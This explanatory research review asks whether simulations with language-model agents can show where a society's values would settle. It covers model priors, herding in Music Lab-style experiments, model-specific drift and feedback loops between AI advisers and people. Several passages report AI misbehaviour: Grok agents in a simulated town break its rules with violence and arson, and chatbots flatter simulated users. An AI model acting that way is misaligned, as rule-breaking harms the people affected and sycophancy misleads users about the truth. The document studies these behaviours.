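| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
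| Perfectly regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% of passages kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The two unfiltered chains started 0.11 apart and finished 0.02 apart. Guo and colleagues consider this consistent with convergence to the prior from any start. But they tested only two starting texts, and the first chain was still falling, from 0.38 in generation 7 to 0.31 in generation 10. The two falling chains may therefore have come close together without reaching an attractor.

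When a larger model scored the passages for qualities such as consistency and the filter kept only the best 70%, the measure stayed at 0.48. Keeping a random 70% didn't help. The chain's end point therefore depended on the outside judgement applied in each generation. Similarly, if a company kept only the survey answers it considered "reasonable" for training, its judgement could change where the town's values settled.

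### Agents that drift towards the facts

These two studies followed the form of texts. An early experiment followed opinions, and its results seemed more encouraging because the simulated groups moved towards the truth. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 play ten people with different backgrounds and opinions. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and gave its own view, which a program scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

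The 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had known answers. Chuang and colleagues presented each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one. Opinions usually started evenly spread around 0. On average, groups ended at −1.33 on the false claims and 0.52 on the true ones, although the personas included some that had been told to believe the opposite.

This resembles truth-tracking. As the agents talked, they moved towards the right answer, often from very different starting beliefs. When all ten began by strongly believing that global warming is a hoax, they ended at −1.3, well on the side of rejecting that claim.

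But the simulation gave the agents no evidence about the climate. The researchers had instructed them not to use outside information, and they could not take measurements. GPT-3.5 had learned the right answer from text written by people who had studied the evidence, and it tended to return to that answer whatever its persona believed. The simulated society took its conclusion from those people, who may have reached it because it was true.

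A control condition supports this explanation. When agents gave their opinion ten times without talking to each other, they still drifted towards the accurate answer. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) later asked six models for their opinions without any persona or discussion. All six agreed that climate change is an important problem and disagreed with the opposite statement.

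The wording of the claim also affected where the agents ended up. When all ten started by strongly denying that global warming is real, they moved only from −2 to −1.2, so they still denied it at the end. A group that responded to evidence about the climate would have ended with the same belief whether the claim was "it is a hoax" or "it is real". GPT-3.5's agents were much more willing to reject a false claim than to accept a true one. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model's training emphasized refuting falsehoods.

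In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), populations of agents played by Mistral and Llama models discussed a puzzle about whether a boat is still the same boat. They came to agree with whichever statement they were given, that the boat was the same or that it was different. The two statements can't both be true in the same sense, so the agents' agreement is little evidence for either one.

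No direct replication of Chuang and colleagues' experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest later test is *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), in which networks of agents discussed true and false claims for thirty rounds. Groups played by Qwen2.5-3B, Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 ended with less than 50% confidence in the false claims, but groups played by other models did not. With the same starting point, changing only the style of the messages, for example from hedged to assertive, greatly changed the final average. The drift towards accuracy therefore occurs only with some models in some settings.

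A researcher could test whether a simulated group can track the truth by inventing a question whose answer isn't in any training data, giving different agents different pieces of evidence, and reversing the evidence in half of the reruns. If the end point reverses too, the agents are responding to the evidence. The method works less well for the town's moral question, because people disagree about what would count as reversed evidence on whether farming is wrong.

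### The same discussion with different models

A more direct way to find out how much of an end point comes from the model is to change only the model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compares six recent models this way. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and answered the same six survey questions after each round. In a control condition, they answered the questions repeatedly without discussion. The table shows the spread of opinions at the end, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1. The spread at the start was 0.47.

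| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | about 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | about 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion as with it, so each agent was probably moving towards the same view on its own. A researcher who saw only the first column might attribute the convergence to discussion. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when left alone, and discussion pulled them back. With Claude Sonnet 5, discussion preserved some disagreement that would otherwise have disappeared.

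The results were different when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents strongly committed positions. Claude Opus 5's agents all stayed on their own side for 20 rounds without discussion, but only 60% did with it, so interaction did cause the change in that case. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps either way. The discussion results come from three to five runs per condition, and the control doesn't perfectly isolate the influence of other agents because it stopped agents from writing statements as well as reading them.

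Equations fitted to other simulations also suggest that the model's own leaning matters a great deal. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that a bias specific to the model and topic improved predictions more than any other mechanism tested. Llama 3.1 followed its own bias almost entirely, while Qwen3 was the model most influenced by its neighbours.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports an even clearer sign. If agents only averaged one another's opinions, a group whose opinions started between 20% and 40% could never leave that range. With some families of models, groups did leave their starting range, apparently pulled towards an anchor that none of the agents had expressed. A researcher could check any rerun for this without fitting an equation.

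The bias doesn't always dominate. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of five DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 agents, identical except for their starting stances, behaved much as classical averaging models predict. The end point of an averaging process depends on where everyone starts, so these groups' end points partly reflected their society's history. Mistral Large's agents fitted the averaging models worst. Researchers should therefore measure how much of an end point belongs to the model for each model and topic.

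### Five towns and how they ended

The most dramatic differences between models come from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran five virtual towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources but different models. Each town had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Ten agents lived in each town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for talking, trading, voting, stealing and fighting. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

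| Model playing the residents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes, no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

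The report gives detailed results for one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran every configuration "several times" and got the same broad outcome each time, but they don't give the number of runs. They make no statistical claims about which models are better, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

Their description of the outcomes as attractor states goes beyond the evidence, because all five towns started the same way. Nobody knows whether the Claude town would have stayed peaceful after a violent first day, or whether the Grok town would have survived with more food. The comparison does show that a researcher with only one of these models could have concluded, depending on the model, that a town with these rules governs itself or that it destroys itself.

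The behaviour of Grok's agents seemed to depend partly on which other models they lived with. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. That town had only three Grok agents, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if the drop holds up, a researcher couldn't work out where a mixed society will settle by studying each model separately.

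### Could a model's prior tell us about people?

However, models get their priors from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about ethics and accounts of how people changed their minds. If a simulated town keeps drifting towards banning cages, this may be because many people who thought about farming came to support a ban. The end point would then belong to the model, but we could still learn something about people from it.

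Griffiths and Kalish's theorem gives this reply some support. When the learners are people, the end of the chain reveals their shared biases. Guo and colleagues recount a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the chain began with, people were teaching one another a rising straight line within four generations. If a model had absorbed the same biases, its chains would reveal them too, at much lower cost.

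Models have absorbed some human tendencies. Guo and colleagues found that rare sentence patterns disappeared from their chains before common ones, and that the losses closely followed a curve based on human language (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). GPT-4 has also successfully predicted how Americans respond to survey experiments, which is more relevant to values because it concerns changes of opinion.

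The prior also comes from the further training that companies use to make their models polite, safe and useful. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that it moved the attractors for length and difficulty. It could also cause a drift towards moderate reform of farming, since a company may prefer its chatbot not to sound extreme. In addition, people who write a lot differ from those who don't, so a model's training data may include thousands of essays against factory farming for every page by someone who works in a slaughterhouse.

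Even a faithful copy of the human prior might only describe present opinion, which a survey does better. To show that the end points of reruns add information, a researcher would need to use them to predict something that surveys miss. For example, the researcher could record where simulated groups settle on a new question, then have real groups discuss it and check whether the simulation predicts the real groups' final opinions better than their initial answers do. The questions should be ones on which different populations are likely to settle on different views, because a model that always predicts moderation will often be right by luck.

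Researchers could also test this by changing the model's training. If the end points belong to the society, training a model mainly on one country's writing should move them towards where people in that country settle. If they move only when the company changes its safety training, they reflect the company more than the society. A historical test could use a model trained on text from before 1930, whose simulated societies might move towards moral changes that happened later, such as wider acceptance of interracial marriage. If they did, that would be much better evidence than a modern model's agreement with modern values, provided that the researchers fixed the questions in advance and didn't pick only the changes the model got right.

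Agreement among existing models is much weaker evidence. Suppose that each of five models has a 70% chance of identifying which of two positions people would settle on, and that the two positions seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors were independent and all five agreed, the odds in favour of their answer would be (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five had learned the same mistakes from the same text, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one model's answer, and the odds would be 7 to 3. Real models are somewhere in between, because companies train them on much of the same web text and often in similar ways afterwards, so five more models trained like the first five would add little evidence.

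Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. If simulated towns with the same residents, rules and starting opinions settle in different places when different models play the residents, at least some of those end points are wrong for the real town.

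## Do reruns of simulated groups turn out like reruns of human groups?

To find out whether a simulated town settles where a real one would, researchers have to compare reruns of simulated groups with reruns of human groups. Experimenters have put separate groups of people through the same choices and recorded where each group ended up. Sometimes the groups diverge and sometimes they converge, and a realistic simulation should do the same in the same circumstances.

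### The same songs in eight worlds

The best-known experiment of this kind is Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). Its website let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The website randomly assigned each visitor who saw these counts to one of eight "worlds". The counts in every world started at zero and included only that world's downloads.

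The worlds had the same songs, the same start and similar visitors, so only chance and the visitors' influence on one another could make their outcomes differ. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts and so chose independently.

They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the website arranged the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, it listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore. In both experiments, the gap between hits and flops was wider in all eight worlds than among the independent visitors. Success was also harder to predict, because a song's share of the downloads varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well,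 but almost any other result was possible.

Someone who saw only one of the worlds would have had little reason to suspect that chance played a part. The visitors in that world seemed to agree about which songs were good, and a critic could have found reasons for their choices. People who try to explain their own society's values are in the same position.

### Popularity that corrects itself

An early lead doesn't have to last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives an example in which 15% of people would choose option A over option B without knowing what others chose. By chance, 95% of the first group choose A. Suppose later people give equal weight to their own preferences and to A's popularity. Then 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share has fallen to 75%, and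 the next people choose A only 45% of the time. The share keeps falling towards 15%.

In this example of self-correction, the crowd's early mistake disappears even though the crowd influences everyone. A keeps its lead only if people who see that a certain percentage has chosen A choose it themselves at least that often, and social influence can be strong without reaching that level.

Asch's conformity experiments illustrate the difference. Participants followed a unanimous wrong majority 37% of the time, but 9% of the time when one other person had given the right answer. So in a real group that started out unanimously wrong, a few people would soon answer correctly, which would make others more likely to do the same.

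Van de Rijt found the same tendency in a reanalysis of Music Lab. The gap between a song's popularity and its quality shrank as more people took part, and it still seemed to be shrinking when the experiment ended. In a new experiment with seven choices and much longer sequences of participants, he gave the less appealing option a false early lead, but the more appealing option overtook it every time.

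"More appealing" means only that more people choose the option when they choose alone. Self-correction returns a group to its members' independent judgment, which may be wrong. If most residents of the town independently believed that caged hens don't suffer, self-correction would return the town to that false belief even after a temporary majority had rejected it.

### Parties that swap sides

Political opinions can behave differently from songs. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They divided the participants among ten worlds. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far, and those in the other two couldn't.

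The parties did not differ significantly on any statement without this information, but with it they split on many, often in opposite directions in different worlds. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats agreed more often than Republicans in some worlds and less often in others. In one world, a majority of Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character while most Republicans rejected it, and in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides.

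The outcome depended heavily on who happened to answer first. The split among the first ten participants predicted the split among later participants, with a correlation of 0.67. The split in the worlds without influence predicted it much less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper gives 0.43 in one passage).

Unrelated opinions also became linked, and the links varied between worlds. People who agreed with a statement on foreign tax policy were more likely to agree with seven other statements in some worlds and less likely to agree with them in others. On average, the correlations between opinions in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another. Some of the links between attitudes that a silicon sample ought to reproduce may therefore be accidents of a society's history, which would probably change if a researcher reran that society from an earlier point.

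Macy and colleagues found no sign of self-correction in an experiment they had designed to prevent it. In Music Lab, every download of an unpopular song raised its count a little, which encouraged the next visitor to download it too. In Macy and colleagues' experiment, participants saw only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters changed what later participants saw only if they reversed the lead.

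In a second version of the experiment, 2,310 people chose an explanation for the parties' positions, then competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would agree more. This seems to have made them focus on the statements themselves. Social influence weakened, and independent opinion now predicted the outcome better than the first ten participants did (0.69 against 0.42).

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain why some groups correct themselves and others lock in on the less appealing option. Let *d* be the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. If 60% of people then choose the better option and 40% the worse one, *d* is 20 percentage points. Let *M* be the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that lock-in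 is possible whenever:

*M > d*

In the example, the worse option can keep an accidental lead if taking a narrow lead raises its chance of being chosen by more than 20 points. Suppose the jump is 30 points, from 25% just below the halfway mark to 55% just above it. If 51% of a group have chosen the option, the chance that it is chosen next is 55%, so its share will tend to rise. When Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including those of van de Rijt and of Macy and colleagues, this condition correctly predicted most cases of lock-in. Groups without a large enough jump usually corrected themselves, although lock-in can also occur without a jump if the option's chance rises steeply enough with its share.

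### Larger groups that agree

Human groups can also reach nearly the same outcome despite starting with many different ideas. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) had 1,480 people name ambiguous shapes from a continuum of 1,500 images with no natural divisions. In every round, two players saw the same three shapes. One typed a label of at most six characters for a highlighted shape, and the other guessed which shape it was. Both earned money if the guess was right.

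Some participants played with the same partner throughout, and others met different partners in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50. They came up with almost 5,000 labels. Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels and divided the continuum differently, and more rounds only entrenched their differences. But the vocabularies of separate groups of 50 overlapped by 50%, and the groups drew category boundaries in similar places.

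Many people independently thought of a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", but most labels occurred to hardly anyone. In a pair, one player's unusual idea can easily become the convention, whereas in a group of 50, several people are likely to think of "crab" on their own, which can give it the critical mass to spread. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this explanation by adding confederates who used the rare label "sumo" for the shapes that other groups called "crab". The confederates made up 37% of each group of 24, and "sumo" became the convention in all six groups. The success of "crab" therefore depended on how many people used it at the start as well as on how well it fitted the shapes.

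This resembles the finding that larger populations of language models settle on the same word more predictably. But the favoured human labels were already more common among individuals before they interacted, so this isn't quite the collective bias that Ashery and colleagues describe.

The way people receive information may explain why larger groups converged in this game while Macy and colleagues' worlds diverged. In the political experiment, everyone after the first participants saw a signal those participants had created, so adding people at the end could not undo an early accident. In the shape-naming game, many pairs played at the same time, and common labels could appear in several places before any label had spread. The town might behave either way, depending on the issue. Its first survey on animal farming pools the opinions that every resident already holds. The outcome on a new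 issue, such as whether to allow meat grown from cells, could instead depend on the opinions of the first few residents who speak up.

### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes a version of Music Lab with language models as the participants. It used 48 new songs so that no model could have read about their popularity. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres. The agent chose four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

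Thirteen models took part, and each played every agent in 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with earlier recommendations counted |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended songs first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents acted one after another and never exchanged messages, so they could influence one another only through the counts and the order of the list.

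The first measure is divergence, which compares a song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*:

*D = Σ p log(p/q)*

The sum runs over all the songs. Suppose two songs each get half of the recommendations when agents choose independently. A world where the split is 60 to 40 then has a divergence of about 0.02, and one where it is 90 to 10 has a divergence of about 0.37. The shares have moved four times as far in the second world, but the divergence is 18 times as large. A large ratio between divergences therefore exaggerates the difference in how far the shares moved.

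On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the humans' under weak influence and four times under strong influence. If the shares changed in similar ways, nine times the divergence would mean the shares moved roughly three times as far.

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same form of influence. It was close to zero when agents chose independently and rose in every model when they saw the counts. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, ten still were, while Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

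Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether a song's final popularity followed independent judgment or the choices of the first 30 agents. The table shows correlations, with the human figures calculated from the original Music Lab data.

| Population | With independent choices, weak influence | With independent choices, strong influence | Between first 30 and later choices, weak influence | Between first 30 and later choices, strong influence |
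|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined what the remaining 690 would recommend, and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered. But early and later recommendations can also correlate without herding. Even when choosing alone, agents played by one model agreed more about the songs than people did, so early and later agents would have made similar choices anyway. This shared taste could explain much of the correlation for GPT-5.

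The third measure is self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with the independent ranking of the songs. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. It rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

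A change close to zero can mean different things for different models. GPT-5's recommendations stayed near its independent judgment, so there was less to correct, while Gemma's moved far from its independent judgment and largely remained there. The worlds also ended after 720 agents, and with more agents, recommendations in some of them might have moved back toward the model's independent judgment.

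### Are better models more like people?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far from independent judgment as reasoning models did under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that scored higher on a broad index of ability also diverged less, with a correlation of -0.85 under strong influence and -0.55 under weak influence. The models also differ in size and training, so these figures don't show that ability itself reduces herding.

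Giving agents more information seemed to reduce the herding. When they could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, perhaps because the songs they read depended less on popularity. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 did not reduce the herding.

The comparison with people is rough. Human visitors listened to music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded their favourites. The agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The songs also differed. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as explanations.

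One of the differences probably makes the models look more human than they are. People tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, and most of the models don't. So when the most popular songs are listed first, people may concentrate on hits partly because of their position, not just their popularity.

Language models do not conform more than people on every task. When Bose gave three open models the Asch line task without naming the experiment, none of them followed the majority's wrong answer. The correct line is obvious, but it is hard to tell from a title whether a song is worth recommending, so the agents may rely on the crowd mainly when they have little other information. A simulated town could then conform too much on an unfamiliar issue and too little on one where the model strongly favors one view.

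### Right actions, wrong result

Checking that each simulated person acts in a given way as often as a real one isn't enough to avoid these problems. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) proves that even when agents match people's probability of every action, for every individual and at every moment, a change can affect the simulated group in the opposite direction from the human one.

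The proof uses a game with two players and two rounds. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1, and they succeed if their choices match in the second round.

1. In the first round, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, without consulting the other.
2. In the second round, player 1 repeats the same choice.
3. If player 2 has not seen player 1's first choice, player 2 also repeats. The players match half the time.
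4. If player 2 has seen it, a human player 2 copies it, while a simulated player 2 chooses the opposite.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that either player chooses 1 in either round | ½ | ½ |
| Chance of success if player 2 sees nothing | ½ | ½ |
| Chance of success if player 2 sees the first choice | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of letting player 2 see it | +½ | −½ |

When player 2 sees the first choice, people always end up agreeing and agents never do. The first row is still the same for people and agents, whether or not player 2 sees the first choice, because copying a random choice and reversing it both produce 1 half the time. A researcher who compared only how often each player chose 1 would therefore wrongly conclude that the simulation was perfect.

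Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about beliefs. Suppose people cooperate only if they think it benefits them, and a new rule raises the share who think so from a quarter to three quarters. Agents with the same beliefs might always cooperate because their training has made them agreeable. The rule would then raise human cooperation by 50 percentage points without changing the agents' cooperation.

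These examples are deliberately extreme, and they show what can happen rather than how often it does. They also suggest measuring how simulated people respond to one another. A researcher who records how player 2 responds to each possible choice by player 1 will easily see the simulated player's mistake. In the town, a simulated dairy farmer would have to match the real one both in how often she defends farming and in how she responds when a neighbour disagrees with her.

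Zheng and colleagues built REFLEX, a set of 30 tasks drawn from well-known experiments on people, to see how often simulated effects go wrong. Each task runs a group of agents under conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether they can punish free riders, and compares the direction of the effect with the human result. The researchers also described each experiment to each model and asked it to predict the direction without running any agents. A model's score is the share of its results that match the human direction minus the share that go the opposite way.

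The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, predicted the right direction 92% of the time. In simulation, its agents produced the right direction 66% of the time and the opposite one 21% of the time, so its score fell from 0.85 for prediction to 0.45 for simulation. All eight models did better at predicting than at simulating, and the lowest simulation score was 0.14.

The tasks were achievable, since agents that followed simple rules scored 0.85. GLM-5.3 had full information about how the simulated environment worked when it wrote those rules, but the rules could use only what an agent could see. Telling GLM-5.3's agents what the model had predicted raised their score to only 0.52, an increase that could be due to chance. Rephrasing their shared instructions had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.59.

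Some of the failures are easy to understand. In one task, agents took turns voting on a comment about extending a library's opening hours. An early upvote should encourage later ones, but the agents upvoted the comment whatever its initial score, so the early vote had no effect. In another, an innovation should have spread further in a tightly clustered network, where people hear about it from several friends. It usually spread less far, because a few agents who connected the cluster to everyone else did not adopt it.

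The agents reproduced direct effects well. The option to punish raised contributions to a common pool for all eight models, although it sometimes lowered them in the SILICA tests. REFLEX also includes a small version of Music Lab with eight agents and eight rounds. Showing the agents popularity counts had the expected effect in half the runs and the opposite effect in the other half. In Hashemi and colleagues' much larger worlds, the counts increased inequality between songs for every model under strong influence, so eight agents may be too few to show the effect reliably.

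Zheng and colleagues use the term "bias cascade" for small errors that build up as agents respond to one another. They sorted the tasks by the number of steps between the change and the outcome, and simulations did worse when there were more steps. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they assigned the steps by hand, tasks with more steps may be harder for other reasons, and they couldn't observe where each simulation went wrong. The gap between prediction and simulation may also be partly due to contamination, since a model can predict the result of a famous experiment by remembering it.

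### End states that people would not have

Errors in how agents respond to one another can change the number of places where a society settles. Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe a smooth response to popularity with the curve:

*f(x) = 1 / {1 + [(1 + d)/(1 − d)] e^(b(1 − 2x))}*

Here *x* is the share of people who have chosen the less appealing option, *f(x)* is the chance that the next person chooses it, and *b* is the strength of social influence. This is the same curve as De Marzo and colleagues' conformity equation, with *b* equal to twice their *β*. When *d* is 0.2, the less appealing option can keep a majority only if *b* exceeds about 3.

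Suppose the town's residents find the case for keeping animal farming slightly less appealing than the case for ending it. If opinion were evenly split, 40% would choose to keep it and 60% to end it. Suppose also that real residents have a *b* of 2 and the agents that represent them have a *b* of 4.

| Residents who now want to keep farming | Chance that the next real resident does | Chance that the next simulated resident does |
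|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 77% | 94% |

If 90% of real residents start out in favour of farming, the next ones to choose favour it only 77% of the time, so support falls. It keeps falling until it reaches about 13%, which is where the real town ends up from any starting point. In the simulated town, support that starts at 90% grows. It settles at about 96% if it starts above roughly 60%, and at about 1% if it starts below that. The simulated town can settle at 96% only because the agents conform too much.

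A researcher who compared the simulated and real towns starting from an even split would find no difference between them. Simulated reruns starting from 10% and 90% would end far apart, and the researcher could conclude that the real town's values depend on its history, when only the simulated town's do.

Without self-correction, the effects of chance events also last longer. Suppose a popular video gives farming a temporary majority in both the real and simulated towns. Real residents might gradually return to their own judgment, as visitors to Music Lab did. If simulated residents don't, that majority will also shape the next AI. We might miss this problem in a short run, because the two towns could look alike until the real one began to recover.

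A simulation can also make the opposite mistake and miss an end state that human groups reach. Macy and colleagues point out that people usually know which party supports a policy but not exactly how popular it is. A simulated town that shows every resident the exact percentages lets dissenters weaken a majority one person at a time. Real residents who know only which side is ahead might stay locked in to the same opinion for years.

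## What would a credible test of AI–society feedback require?

In most reruns of simulated societies, the agents influence only one another. They have no AI adviser that learns from their opinions, but a value-equilibrium test is meant to measure the effect of such an adviser.

Adding an adviser creates a circularity, because the adviser and the residents are all language models, and often the same one. An adviser that shares the residents' preferences will recommend views they were already inclined to adopt, and a researcher can easily mistake the resulting agreement for persuasion.

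### One model on both sides

Suppose 40% of the simulated town's residents initially want animal farming to end. Model A plays both the residents and the adviser, and after a year support has reached 65%. The researcher then tries other combinations, some with a second model, B. The table shows hypothetical support after a year.

| | No adviser | Model A as adviser | Model B as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
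| Model A as residents | 55% | 65% | 58% |
| Model B as residents | 42% | 45% | 52% |

Support rose by 25 points in the first run, but that run alone can't show how much of the rise the adviser caused. Support among model A's residents rises by 15 points with no adviser. In either town, an adviser running on the other model adds 3 points, while one running on the residents' own model adds 10. So 15 of the 25 points come from the residents' own drift, 3 from the advice, and 7 from the adviser and residents sharing a model. Real people don't share their training with their AI, so 3 points is the better guess at the adviser's effect on them, provided that simulated residents respond to advice as people do.

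The simulations by Qiu and colleagues have this problem, because GPT-4.1 Nano played both the public and the authority it consulted. On all four topics they tested, opinions gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average started near 0.5 and ended near 0.9, whereas an authority that averaged the public's opinions would have kept it near 0.5. The authority may have exaggerated whichever view was more popular, which would be a real effect of feedback, or GPT-4.1 Nano may be biased towards one side of that question in both roles. Runs without the authority, or with a different model in that role, would help separate these explanations.

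Simulated residents may also be too easy to persuade. Companies train chatbots to be agreeable, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al.) lists the resulting sycophancy among the main obstacles to simulation. It cites evidence that GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do, and even more when prompted to. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models told to play a user revert to an assistant's long, polite replies. Their cooperativeness makes the AI systems they talk to look better than they are.

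An adviser in a simulated town may also give advice that it wouldn't give to real residents. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that chatbots were more sycophantic and more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones, partly because the simulated users talked differently from people.

Changing the model that plays the users is an easy check, but researchers need to repeat it for every outcome they care about. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, found that the change hardly affected how often each assistant was sycophantic (DeepSeek's rate, for example, stayed between 38% and 42%) but did affect the test's other main measure.

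### What the loop does to people

Some experiments avoid the circularity by using real people on one side of the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to other people:

1. Fifty people saw 100 sets of faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
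2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. A new group of people, who had answered "sad" half the time on their own, then judged more sets. After each answer they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, became "sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% by the last block.

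The bias did not grow in this way when people replaced the classifier. People who had studied the first group's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, and people who then saw this second group's answers did not become more biased.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt. But when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because nothing else in the data could improve its guesses. Moral opinions may be noisy too, if people with similar backgrounds often disagree. An adviser that always gave the most likely answer could then turn a 53% majority into unanimous advice, while one that reproduced the range of opinion would not.

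This experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a second classifier on the last group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. The face task also had a correct answer, and Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement. The town's residents have no known correct answer about animal farming to check against, so they can't easily notice that their adviser is biased.

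Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in ordinary chatbot use. They studied a year of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through a website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. Then they checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a newer version of GPT, reasoning that most other influences change gradually.

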